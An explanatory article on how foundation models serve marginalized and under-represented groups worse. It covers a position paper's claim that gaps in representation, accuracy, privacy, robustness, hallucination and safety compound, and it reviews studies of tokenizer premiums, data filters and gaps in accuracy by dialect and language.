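# Cascading disparities in foundation models: how gaps in accuracy, privacy, robustness and safety compound for marginalized groups

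## Background: foundation models, marginalized groups and the claim of a cascade

Foundation models are large machine-learning models that developers train once, on broad data, and then adapt to many tasks. The best known are the language models behind chatbots; others handle images, speech or the structure of proteins. These models serve some groups of people worse than others. A model may answer one group's questions less accurately, leak more of their private data, fail more easily on their input, or protect them less from abuse. Researchers call each of these differences a disparity, or gap, and have mostly studied the different kinds separately. Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh (2024), in *Position*, a position paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, argued that the gaps are connected in a cascade that begins in the way a model represents people internally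 and most harms groups that society already marginalizes.

### How developers make a foundation model

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" at Stanford University in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose "foundation" because such a model is intentionally unfinished and serves as a common base on which other people build applications. Developers train older, task-specific models from scratch on labelled examples of one job, such as X-rays that doctors have marked as healthy or diseased. A later survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), lists three features that distinguish foundation models from their predecessors: broad data, training without human labels, and adaptability to many uses.

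Developers start by collecting text, images or audio, much of it from the internet. They then remove duplicates and harmful material and try to improve the balance of topics and sources. Bommasani and colleagues point out that even the most permissive crawl of the web involves some selection, so no neutral sample exists.

The next stage is pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a sentence, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons) so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. The method can use so much data because nobody has to label it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the process runs over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a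 base model with wide but unfocused abilities.

Adaptation fits the base model to a particular use. Developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. They can also train it on human preferences by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Or they can prompt it, which means putting instructions or examples in the input without changing the weights.

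Deployment then places the model inside a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers keep collecting feedback and updating the product after release. The stages often overlap, and different companies may handle different stages, so a company that deploys a chatbot may have had no say in the data used to train its model.

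### Embeddings

A neural network turns each input into numbers and transforms them layer by layer. The list of numbers that represents an input at some point inside the model is the input's embedding. For a speech model, *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) writes the embedding of a recording *x* as *z* = pool(*f*(*x*)). Here *f* is the pretrained model with its weights held fixed, which turns each moment of the recording into numbers, and "pool" takes the mean and standard deviation of those numbers over time. Recordings of any length therefore produce lists of the same length.

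The list is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and inputs that the model treats as similar lie close together. Developers can therefore add a small classifier that takes the embedding as input. The classifier needs few labelled examples because pretraining has already captured most of the relevant information.

A classifier that receives only a foundation model's embeddings cannot recover distinctions that the embeddings lack. If the model gives the same embedding to two expressions that mean different things in one dialect, the classifier must treat them alike, however many labelled examples its developer collects. Fine-tuning can separate the two embeddings because it changes the weights that produce them, but only if someone notices the problem and has suitable data.

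### Measuring a gap

The simplest disparity to define is the accuracy gap. Let A(*g*) be the share of correct answers for group *g*. Then

accuracy gap = max A(*g*) − min A(*g*),

the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups. Software libraries include the measure ready-made. The documentation of PyTorch's *SubgroupAccuracyDifference* has a miniature case with four predictions, two for each of two groups. Both predictions are right for one group and both are wrong for the other, so the accuracies are 100% and 0% and the gap is 1.0, the largest possible.

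Real gaps are smaller. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested OpenAI's speech model gpt-realtime-2 on 120 texts, each with a comprehension question. Twenty-four synthetic voices read every text in four speaking styles, for a total of 11,520 trials. The model answered correctly 93.8% of the time for General American voices, 91.2% for Indian English, 89.6% for Spanish-accented English and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented English. The gap between General American and Mandarin-accented voices was 5.7 percentage points. It looks worse in terms of errors, since the model answered wrongly 11.9% of the time for Mandarin-accented voices, nearly twice the 6.2% for General American ones.

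Every voice read the same texts, so differences in what the speakers said cannot explain the gap. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because when the researchers randomly reassigned whole voices to accent groups 10,000 times, a gap this large appeared less than once in a thousand. A single Google speech synthesizer produced all the voices, so part of the gap could reflect how it renders accents. A check on other speech models suggests that this does not explain the whole gap, since disparities on the synthetic voices predicted those on real recordings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86.

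The formula uses only the scores of the best-served and worst-served groups, so the Indian and Spanish-accented voices could have scored anything between those two without changing the result. It also gives a group of fifty people the same weight as a group of fifty million. Because accuracy in a very small group varies widely by chance, a researcher who compares many small groups without testing for chance will find a sizeable gap even if the model treats everyone alike. The same subtraction works for other quantities, such as the share of a group's records that an attacker can extract. For harms like this, the group with the highest figure is the worst off.

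### Two meanings of "minority"

In sociology, a minority is a group with less power, whatever its size. Black South Africans under apartheid were a minority in this sense, although they were most of the population. In statistics, a minority is a group with few records. The two meanings are easy to confuse in writing about AI, so separate terms help. *Marginalized* describes groups that society systematically excludes and discriminates against, on grounds such as race, gender, disability, religion or poverty, which is how Farnadi and colleagues define the groups they study. *Under-represented* describes any subset that is rare in the training data, whether or not its members are disadvantaged.

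People who are marginalized in society are often also underrepresented in data. Those with poor access to technology leave fewer traces online, and those with reason to fear exposure may withhold their data. Farnadi and colleagues note that a group can be rare in a dataset without being rare in the world, since a large population may write little on the web. But the overlap is only partial, and some groups are marginalized in just one of these two senses.

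Luxembourgish has around 400,000 speakers, according to *ltzGLUE* (2026), which introduced the first unified set of language-understanding tests for it. The language is under-researched, but it is the national language of one of the richest countries in the world, so its speakers are under-represented without being marginalized. They may still get worse service, because current systems underperform in languages that are less common in their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A gap for Luxembourgish would therefore be evidence about the effect of rarity, but only weak evidence about the effect of social disadvantage.

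Women, by contrast, make up half of humanity, though sociologists have described them as a minority in terms of power since the 1950s. A general shortage of text about women is implausible, so where a model serves them badly, the more likely cause is what the text contains and who wrote it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) offers some evidence. For each identity, the study collected answers to open questions from two groups of people in the United States: members of the group, and outsiders who answered as they imagined a member would. Four language models from 2023 then answered in the role of a member. On two questions where identity is relevant, including one about immigration, the models' answers as a woman were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to women's own answers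 in 26 of 48 comparisons across models and measures, a little over half. These results show that models can misportray even a large group, but the models tested have long been superseded, so the results don't establish how badly current models do so.

A harder case is a group that is well represented by a count of records because many people write about it, mostly with hostility. Wang and colleagues argue that text naming an identity is more often about the group than from it, because authors rarely state their own identity as they write. When they asked the models what life is like for a member of a group, the answers were closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, answered the immigration question by saying that it could not see pictures of crowds at the border.

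The same test gave 23 of 24 for white people, who are neither rare in the data nor marginalized. Wang and colleagues suggest that white Americans seldom mention their own race, which leaves others to bring it up. So the effect appears to come from who writes about a group, and it can occur without ill will. Hostile authors make it more harmful, because adding more of their text would increase mentions of the group while teaching the model more of their views about it. Farnadi and colleagues allow for this when they describe data on marginalized groups as missing, under-represented or *misrepresented*.

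Finally, people can belong to two groups at once, and separate figures for each group can hide how poorly a model works for people in both. In a hypothetical example with four equally large groups, a model is right for 70% of Black women and for 90% of Black men, white women and white men. Its accuracy is 80% for women and 90% for men, a gap of 10 points, and the gap by race is also 10 points. But the gap between Black women and each of the other three groups is 20 points. A group's accuracy is an average over its subgroups, so at least one subgroup does no better than the whole group. Dividing groups further can therefore widen the measured gap between the best and worst results or leave it unchanged, but never narrow it. It also leaves fewer records in each subgroup for training and measurement.

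### The claim of a cascade

Farnadi and colleagues start from three features that they attribute to data on marginalized groups. The samples are few. The distribution (which kinds of record occur, and how often) differs from that of the majority, for instance in language use or behaviour. The distribution is also complex, because the group is internally varied and has its own cultural patterns and history. These features describe a dataset and do not by themselves establish disadvantage. Luxembourgish text, for example, has some of them. Farnadi and colleagues call their definition data-centric and acknowledge that marginalization is also social and political, involving barriers to resources and power and little say in how technology is made.

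Pooling data can also misrepresent groups even when none of them is short of records. In the paper's illustration, four equally weighted groups each have a different bell-shaped distribution, and the curve for the pooled data matches none of them. A model that fits the pooled curve would therefore misdescribe all four groups.

The authors argue from these features that training does not capture the group's variety. The group's representation "flattens", meaning that differences that matter among its members shrink or vanish in the embeddings. They define this representation disparity as "constrained complexity in learned embeddings due to data limitations" and consider it the cause of seven other disparities. As is usual in a position paper, the argument rests on earlier studies and reasoning, with no new experiment.

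| Disparity | What it means for the group | How the authors trace it to representation |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Embeddings capture less of the group's real variation | The root itself |
| Performance | More errors in the tasks to which people put the model | Tasks that involve the group rely on embeddings that express too little about it |
| Privacy | The model memorizes more of the group's individual records | Lacking a general pattern, the model spends capacity on single records, which stand out as outliers and are easier to attack |
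| Robustness | Less reliable behaviour under changed or hostile input | Poor embeddings make the output sensitive to minor changes |
| Hallucination | More invented content | The model is less certain about the group and fills in details that the data do not support |
| Model understanding | Explanations of the model's behaviour are less trustworthy | Behaviour that depends on memorized records is inconsistent and hard to explain |
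| Multiplicity | Outputs are more arbitrary, and chance in training or generation decides more of them | Limited representation leaves predictions unsettled |
| Safety | More stereotypes, and slurs that detectors miss | The model fails to recognise the group's language, context and needs |

These eight gaps overlap. The authors grant that hallucination and multiplicity could count as kinds of performance disparity, and say they list them separately to draw attention to them. Their abstract names only six gaps, omitting those two and listing "interpretability" instead of model understanding. Some of the links between gaps are therefore close to true by definition, because a model that invents more facts about a group is less accurate about it. The authors also argue that foundation models make the problem harder than task-specific models do, and the remedies they propose focus mainly on representation.

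### What it could mean for gaps to be connected

They write that the eight gaps "interact and reinforce each other" and have a cumulative effect on marginalized communities. This could describe at least four different relations between gaps. Speakers of a rare dialect, for example, might face two gaps: the model makes more errors on their text and memorizes more of their records.

The weakest relation is that both gaps affect the same people. Facing both may well be worse for the speakers than facing either alone, but the gaps could have unrelated causes. A researcher only has to measure both gaps for the same groups in the same model to establish this relation.

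Alternatively, the two gaps may share a cause. If poor embeddings lead to both errors and memorization, better embeddings should shrink both gaps, whereas a repair that reduces only the errors would leave memorization unchanged. Under the claim that representation is the root, it is likewise the shared cause of the other seven gaps.

A separate part of the claim is that one gap produces another. Gaps in representation are said to cause each further gap, and some of the further gaps are also said to cause others: memorization makes a model harder to explain, and uncertainty leads to hallucination. The direction of these links matters because, if memorization causes poor explanations, reducing it should improve them, but a better method of explanation would not improve privacy.

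Each gap may also enlarge the other, which is what "reinforce" strictly means. As an invented example, suppose the error gap and the memorization gap would each be 4 points on a common scale if neither affected the other. If each point of the error gap adds half a point to the memorization gap, with no effect in return, the memorization gap rises to 6 and the error gap stays at 4. If the effect runs both ways at the same strength, each gap settles at 8, since 8 = 4 + ½ × 8. A repair that cut the error gap's starting value from 4 to 2 would then lower the error gap by about 2.7 points and the memorization gap by about 1.3, even though the repair did not act on memorization directly.

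## How a model can represent some groups poorly

Farnadi and colleagues use the manifold hypothesis, a common assumption in machine learning, to explain how a cascade can begin in embeddings that represent some groups worse than others. A photograph or a paragraph takes thousands of numbers to record, but real photographs and paragraphs differ from each other in far fewer ways. Under this hypothesis, they therefore lie on or near a surface of few dimensions (a manifold) inside a much larger space. A good embedding follows that surface, changing when something meaningful in the input changes, whichever group the input comes from. An embedding with a representation disparity misses more of these changes for some groups than for others. *Learning Representational Disparities* (Ravishankar, Shah and Neill, 2025) uses almost the same term differently, for differences between how an actual human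 decision-maker and a fairer one see the same case.

### Flattening

In African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, while "he driving" means that he is driving now. A model trained mostly on mainstream English could fail to learn this distinction, treat both sentences as faulty versions of "he is driving", and give them nearly the same embedding.

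This kind of flattening can happen even when the data contain no mistakes. Suppose each record has two features, and the model must reconstruct both from a single number, a weighted sum of the two. Group A makes up 95% of the records and varies only in the first feature, while group B makes up the other 5% and varies only in the second. Within each group, the feature that varies has a variance of 1, and all the averages are 0. The first feature then accounts for 95% of the total variance, so the model with the smallest average squared error keeps that feature and drops the other. Every member of A gets a distinct embedding, but every member of B gets 0, even though B is as varied as A. If the model could keep two numbers per record, it would lose nothing.

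### What averaging does to a small group

Averaging can also settle on a value that is simply wrong for the smaller group. Let a model have a single adjustable parameter, θ. The value 0 fits group A best, the value 1 fits group B best, and the groups again make up 95% and 5% of the data. The average squared error is

L(θ) = 0.95 θ² + 0.05 (1 − θ)².

Its slope is 2θ − 0.1, which is zero at θ = 0.05. At that value the loss is 0.05² = 0.0025 for A and 0.95² = 0.9025 for B. Without B in the data, training would have set θ to 0 and B's loss would have been 1, so including B reduced its loss by less than a tenth. Each record of B pulls on the parameter 19 times as hard as a record of A because it is 19 times as far from its best value, but A has 19 times as many records, so the pulls cancel. Farnadi and colleagues describe the same effect as conflicting gradients, where different records push the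 parameters in different directions during training. Giving the groups equal weight would move θ to 0.5 and equalize their losses at 0.25 without eliminating them.

A model with one parameter for each group can fit both values. Its error is 0.95 θ_A² + 0.05 (1 − θ_B)², which falls to zero at θ_A = 0 and θ_B = 1, so fitting one group does not increase the error for the other.

Large models can represent many patterns, so a shortage of capacity explains less about them than about small models. Farnadi and colleagues grant that more capacity could help in theory, but they expect the cost of computing to rule it out. Even with ample capacity, the model has to recognise from the input which value applies, so it must detect some trace of the group or its dialect. It also needs enough records of B to estimate B's value. The absolute number of records matters more for this than their share of the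 data, and 5% of a web-scale dataset may be billions of words.

Training time also matters. With the two-parameter model and simple gradient descent at a step size of 0.1, each step shrinks A's error by 19% and B's by 1%. After 20 steps, 1.5% of A's initial error remains, compared with 82% of B's. B needs about 420 steps to reach 1.5%, so a developer who stops once the average looks good stops too early for B. Common optimizers rescale the steps for each parameter, which reduces the effect.

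None of this helps if the group's text reaches the model in poor condition or not at all, and two steps before training can cause either problem.

### Tokenizers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has its own starting list of numbers. Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes, merges the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate this with the phrase "she shakes shoes". The first merge joins "s" and "h", the second joins the preceding space to "sh", and the third joins "e" and "s". If the sample is mostly English, the merges produce mostly English words and word parts,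 so a word in Amharic may stay split into many small fragments.

The tokenization premium is the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number the same text takes in English. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Even when text was split into characters or bytes, the lengths differed more than fourfold for some pairs of languages.

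Newer vocabularies are much better for some languages. On 997 translated sentences, Churchill and Skiena found that the premium for Bengali fell from 9.70 with OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-2 and GPT-3 to 1.72 with the one for GPT-4o. The premium for Shan, a language of Myanmar, fell from 19.09 to 8.10, and Amharic's was still 5.91 with the newer tokenizer. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) used translated news to test the tokenizers of models widely used in 2026. Depending on the tokenizer, the median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English. Serval may have an interest in the result, because his company is developing a tokenizer for French, but anyone can repeat most of these counts with public files.

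| Language | Lowest premium (tokenizer) | Highest premium (tokenizer) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, simplified | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Mistral) |
| French | 1.31 (Mistral) | 1.58 (Llama 3) |
| Wolof | 1.62 (OpenAI) | 1.79 (Qwen3) |
| Hindi | 1.34 (Gemma 3) | 4.56 (Qwen3) |
| Khmer | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Mistral) |

Differences between tokenizers matter as much as differences between languages. Hindi's premium is more than three times as high with one developer's tokenizer as with another's, so a high premium is not a fixed property of the language. Premiums also don't closely follow social disadvantage, since French has a higher premium than Chinese on six of the seven tokenizers that Serval compared. Wolof has far less text online than Hindi but a lower premium, probably because it shares the Latin alphabet with English. The alphabet doesn't fully explain the differences, though. *Measuring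 the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Yoruba, which also uses Latin letters, had the highest premium of the languages tested on GPT-4o's tokenizer. The paper suggests Yoruba's accent marks and its frequency in the training text as possible reasons.

Training tokenizers on equal amounts of text in each language would narrow the gap in token counts but not close it. Serval trained small tokenizers on French and English text, varying only the proportions. Raising the share of French from zero to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17, and adding more French helped little. But Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language, for 97 languages. Even with the same amount of text and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed many more tokens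 than others for the same content. This is partly because most tokenizers never merge across a space, and languages differ in how many spaces they use. Letting merges cross spaces narrowed the differences, as did choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language.

A high premium makes a model more expensive to use, because companies charge by the token. It also reduces how much text the model can take in at once, because that limit is set in tokens. At Khmer's premium of 14.32, a limit of 128,000 tokens holds only as much text as about 8,900 tokens of English.

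It is unclear whether splitting text into more tokens also makes the embeddings worse, because the model's later layers may put the pieces back together. Churchill and Skiena added single tokens to a small Llama model for characters that its tokenizer had previously split into several, and estimated the new tokens' embeddings from the model's own processing. The last layer often produced similar results either way, which suggests that splitting a character need not destroy its meaning. Arnett and colleagues describe the link between token counts and model performance as uncertain, because several earlier studies found a link but a careful set of experiments in English found none.

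Some older tokenizers replace any character outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so different words become identical before the model processes them. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found that Tucano, a tokenizer built for Portuguese, replaces up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts this way. This makes the premium look low, because a long stretch of text counts as one token. The same problem probably explains a result in Churchill and Skiena's comparison, where Google's multilingual BERT from 2018 appears to use half as many tokens for Shan as for English. They interpret this as efficiency, but a vocabulary that lacks most of the script would produce the same figure. Tokenizers that fall back on bytes, as most recent ones do, don't have this problem.

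### Filters on web data

Developers also discard much of the text they collect. A quality filter is typically a small classifier that scores each page by its resemblance to text the developer trusts. OpenAI trained its filter for GPT-3 to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. Scores were one percentage point higher where the median home value was twice as high, and all the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. The filter also gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores, so it did not select for accuracy.

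In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched open training datasets for African American Language. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the general-purpose datasets, and 0.0009% in one that keeps only educational text. Of 16 automatic filters, 13 were more likely to remove it than to remove mainstream English associated with white Americans. One of the datasets, C4, has versions with and without a blocklist of offensive words. The counts for the two versions imply that the blocklist removed about 37% of the documents identified as African American Language, compared with about 8% of all documents.

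The blocklist also changed the text that remained. Omitting a form of "to be", as in "he driving", was the variety's most common feature before filtering but was far less common afterward. Such a filter removes some of the evidence a model would need to learn one of the group's own dimensions. This is about as much as a study of data can show about how flattening starts.

The counts are rough because a classifier trained on Twitter identified the documents. When native speakers checked a sample, fewer than half had recognisable features of the variety. Among the filtered texts that did, the speakers judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker; most of these did not seem to be human writing, and others were corporate advertising that imitated the dialect. Collecting more documents like these would add little of the group's real variation. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of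 sources matters more than filtering. Most of the filters tested favoured transcripts of ordinary conversation over tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online.

Filters can also differ in whether they remove more text about women or men. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over web text that names identifiable people. A blocklist of sexual terms removed 4.2% of the text naming Western women and 2.3% of that naming Western men. A quality filter modelled on popular web pages removed 33.1% of the text naming Western women and 44.6% of that naming Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which holds for the blocklist and most of the toxic-language classifiers. However, the quality filters removed far more text in total, and mostly removed a larger share of the text naming men.

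Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to more identities in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. The same blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people, 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people and 99.3% of those that mention Central Americans. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged. The last figure therefore means that this blocklist flagged nearly all of the filtered sentences about Central Americans, not that developers lose 99% of the text about them. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filtered sentences in a sample of 500, though the sample deliberately over-represented cases on which the automatic systems disagreed. Like the previous audit, this one counts text *about*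 a group, which is weak evidence of how much text *by* its members survives.

### Encoding a group is not the same as representing it well

Demographic encoding is the degree to which someone can infer a person's group from an embedding. Researchers measure it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the group from the embedding alone. Demographic encoding is easily confused with representation disparity, but the two can vary independently. Suppose that a speech model places every recording with a certain accent at the same point, far from all other recordings. A probe will identify the accent perfectly, even though the model has lost every difference among its speakers. A model could also preserve all the differences within two groups but mix the groups so thoroughly that no probe can separate them.

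Stereotyped association is a separate problem, such as when a model places women's names nearer to "nurse" than to "surgeon". This can happen whether or not the model represents differences among women in detail, and moving the names would weaken the stereotype without adding any detail. Methods that erase group information from embeddings target encoding, and may do harm if a model needs that information to choose the right pattern, as in the two-parameter example.

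*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) shows that encoding is also a poor guide to unequal accuracy. The researchers left the weights of Rad-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays, unchanged and trained adapters on top of it. These small networks classify eight findings, such as pneumonia, and each used a different set of the model's 12 layers. The researchers then probed each adapter for the patient's recorded race and compared its performance across groups, on a test set that they had balanced by group while preserving how common each disease was.

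Gupta and colleagues scored everything by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes predicted race at 0.86 to 0.88 with layers 2 to 5 and at about 0.95 with layers 9 to 12. They report the largest performance gaps for the early layers, where encoding was weakest, although the late layers should have had larger gaps if strong encoding caused unequal performance. A mixture of layers from across the network also had large gaps, and it encoded race almost as strongly as the late layers. Encoding strength therefore did not predict the gaps in either direction.

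The study covers one model and one dataset. It compares only strong and stronger encoding of race, since even 0.86 is far above chance, so it cannot show what would happen in a model that did not encode race at all. Its results are evidence against using encoding as a warning sign, but they do not test the flattening argument, because the study did not measure how much variation within each group the layers preserved.

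### Measuring the quality of a representation

Testing that argument requires measuring the embeddings themselves. Many studies use distances, such as the distance between the average embeddings of two groups. Farnadi and colleagues object that these distances can look normal even after many dimensions have collapsed. Two groups can be a reasonable distance apart even if every member of one group has the same embedding.

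They propose measuring the geometry of the manifold instead. One simple version counts the directions in which a group's embeddings vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the independent directions, the effective number of dimensions is (Σλ)² / Σλ². Variances of 1 and 1 give 2, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1 give about 1.1, because almost all the variation lies along one line. This would detect the flattening of group B in the earlier example. But the formula doesn't distinguish random noise from meaningful variation, and it tends to give lower values for small samples, so a rare group can look flat because the researcher has few of its records. Groups may also differ in how varied they are on a given subject, and researchers cannot tell from the embeddings alone how much variation there was to capture.

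Farnadi and colleagues also suggest measuring smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which the distance between any two embeddings is never more than K times the distance between their inputs. A low constant means that small changes to an input change its embedding only slightly, which is useful for judging robustness. But the constant is seriously flawed as a measure of representation, because a model that gives every member of a group the same embedding gets the best possible score, 0, even though those embeddings preserve none of the differences between members.

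Accuracy on a task avoids these problems, but it covers only the distinctions that the task requires, and a low score does not show whether the embeddings are at fault. A more direct test would take pairs of expressions that members of a group tell apart, such as "he be driving" and "he driving", and check whether a simple classifier can separate their embeddings as well as it separates those of comparable pairs in the majority's language. Speakers of each variety would have to write the pairs, and the test could find only the distinctions they think to include.

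## Unequal accuracy and invented content

A performance disparity is a difference between groups in how well a model does a task for them. The accuracy gap defined earlier measures it when every question has one correct answer. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made such measurements famous by testing three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Unlike those programs, a foundation model does many tasks, and its gap for the same group can be two points on one task and fourteen on another.

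A hallucination disparity is a special case of unequal accuracy in which a model invents content more often for some groups than for others. It needs its own measure because invented content mostly appears in open-ended text, which has no single correct answer.

### Accuracy by language

Researchers call a language low-resource if little digital text exists in it, however many people speak it. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, classified languages by their share of a large public archive of web pages. Bengali, with 273 million speakers, was low-resource, while Polish, with 41 million, was high-resource.

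*HealMed* (2026) tested models on six sets of medical questions in nine languages. The gap in mean accuracy between six better-resourced languages and Thai, Swahili and Zulu was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points for the five proprietary models, but 21.7 points for Qwen3-32B-thinking, the most accurate of the other models. The middle half of the models spanned 8.5 points of accuracy in English and 44.4 in Zulu, so the choice of model matters far more to a Zulu speaker than to an English speaker.

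Gaps are larger still in languages with almost no digital text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) uses a test on which guessing scores 50%. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model, scored 98.6% in the best-resourced languages and 66.7% in the least-resourced ones, where the other models scored between 60% and 69%. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored 91.0 for translation quality in well-resourced languages and 75.4 in low-resource African and South American ones. The next-best model scored 43.7 in those low-resource languages.

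These results fit the claim that scarce data leads to poor service. They don't show that poor embeddings are the reason, because a model trained on little Zulu text has also had fewer chances to learn facts or instructions in Zulu.

A model can also be equally accurate for two groups and still serve them unequally. In *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), eight models judged whether claims were true, in English and seven other languages. Of the claims that a model judged correctly in English, it judged 15.7% wrongly in translation. A correction method closed three quarters of the accuracy gap on average, but lowered this share only to 12.3%. The gap can shrink more than the share because a model may correctly judge some claims in Turkish that it gets wrong in English, which offsets the claims it gets wrong only in Turkish.

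### Accuracy by dialect

Researchers can avoid some of these complications by comparing dialects of one language, keeping a question's content and changing only its grammar and vocabulary. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how they rewrite the question. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert questions into African American English, and all seven models they tested became less accurate. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell by 7.6 points in science and technology, 11.7 in the humanities and 14.2 in social science, compared with only 1.8 on a test of symbolic reasoning.

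In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) instead applied fixed grammatical rules to MMLU, and the smaller GPT-4o mini lost only 2.3 points. The two studies used different texts as well as different models. When Zhou and colleagues converted their questions back into standard English, the questions were 93.7% equivalent in meaning to the originals, so changes in meaning may account for some of their larger drop.

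Pan and colleagues prefer to count only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. On these questions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 7.7%. This figure exaggerates the effect of dialect, because accuracy on them can only stay the same or fall. A model that had guessed some of its answers would lose accuracy on a second attempt even if the questions were unchanged. GPT-4o mini answered 71.5% of all questions correctly in standard English, so losing 7.7% of those would lower its overall accuracy by 5.5 points. Its overall accuracy fell by 2.3 points, so it gained roughly 3 points on questions it had got wrong in standard English.

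Three grammatical features caused much of the drop: "y'all", "it's" in place of "there is", and leaving out a form of "to be". In three American dialects, each feature alone accounted for 64% to 85% of the loss on the questions where it could occur. Deas and colleagues found that a blocklist had made the omission of "to be" far less common in a web dataset. Such filtering may contribute to the errors, but neither study tested this.

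Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested eight newer models on 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, and all eight did worse in African American English than in standard English. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered directly, it got 63.3% right in standard English and 59.6% in African American English. Step-by-step reasoning raised those scores to 91.1% and 88.0%, narrowing the gap from 3.7 points to 3.1. It also narrowed the gap in three other models but widened it in the remaining four, most of all in the larger of two Qwen-3 models, from 2.7 points to 4.4. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, had described such reasoning as helpful but insufficient, which Yang's figures support for only half of the models.

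Yang also found that, in the models' embeddings, the African American English version of a problem stayed closer to the original than translations or versions with scrambled characters did. Yet it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with at most 1.2 for the others. Embedding distance therefore does not explain the errors. Neither does the tokenizer, since processing text character by character did not systematically narrow the gap.

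Flattening remains possible, because it also brings embeddings close together, as in the earlier example of "he be driving". However, Zhou and colleagues found that a prompt with several instructions, including to recognise the dialect and answer as an expert teacher, cut GPT-4's gap on MMLU from 10.7 points to 4.8, mainly by raising accuracy in African American English from 71.8% to 78.8%. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the model must have retained enough of the meaning of the extra questions it answered correctly.

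### Invented content

The usual fairness metrics compare a model's output with a correct label for each case. A biography has no such label because many different texts could be right, and a single text may contain forty true statements and ten false ones.

Chataigner and colleagues therefore used FActScore, which counts statements. One language model splits a text into short statements, each with a single fact. It then looks at a relevant passage from Wikipedia and decides whether the passage supports each statement. The score is

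FActScore = *p* × (supported statements ÷ all statements),

where *p* lowers the score of texts with very few statements. Without it, a biography consisting of one true statement would score 100%.

Researchers had six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families write biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. In the comparison they consider most suitable, they prompted the models in the target language, translated the answers into English and checked them against English Wikipedia.

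| Language group | Mean FActScore | Statements per biography |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 82 |
| High-resource | 69.3% | 73 |
| Medium-resource | 61.3% | 59 |
| Low-resource | 47.6% | 34 |

Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of 59 supported and 23 unsupported statements in an English biography, compared with 16 supported and 18 unsupported in a biography in a low-resource language. The low-resource biography has slightly fewer unsupported statements, but they make up more than half of its statements.

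The measure is imperfect because an unsupported statement may be true but missing from Wikipedia. Even English Wikipedia pages scored only 90% to 100% when checked against themselves. The researchers also excluded answers in the wrong language, which removed most of the Javanese and Malay answers. Because most of the 485 people described are American or speak English, the results concern disparities between people who ask in different languages and offer little evidence about disparities between the people described.

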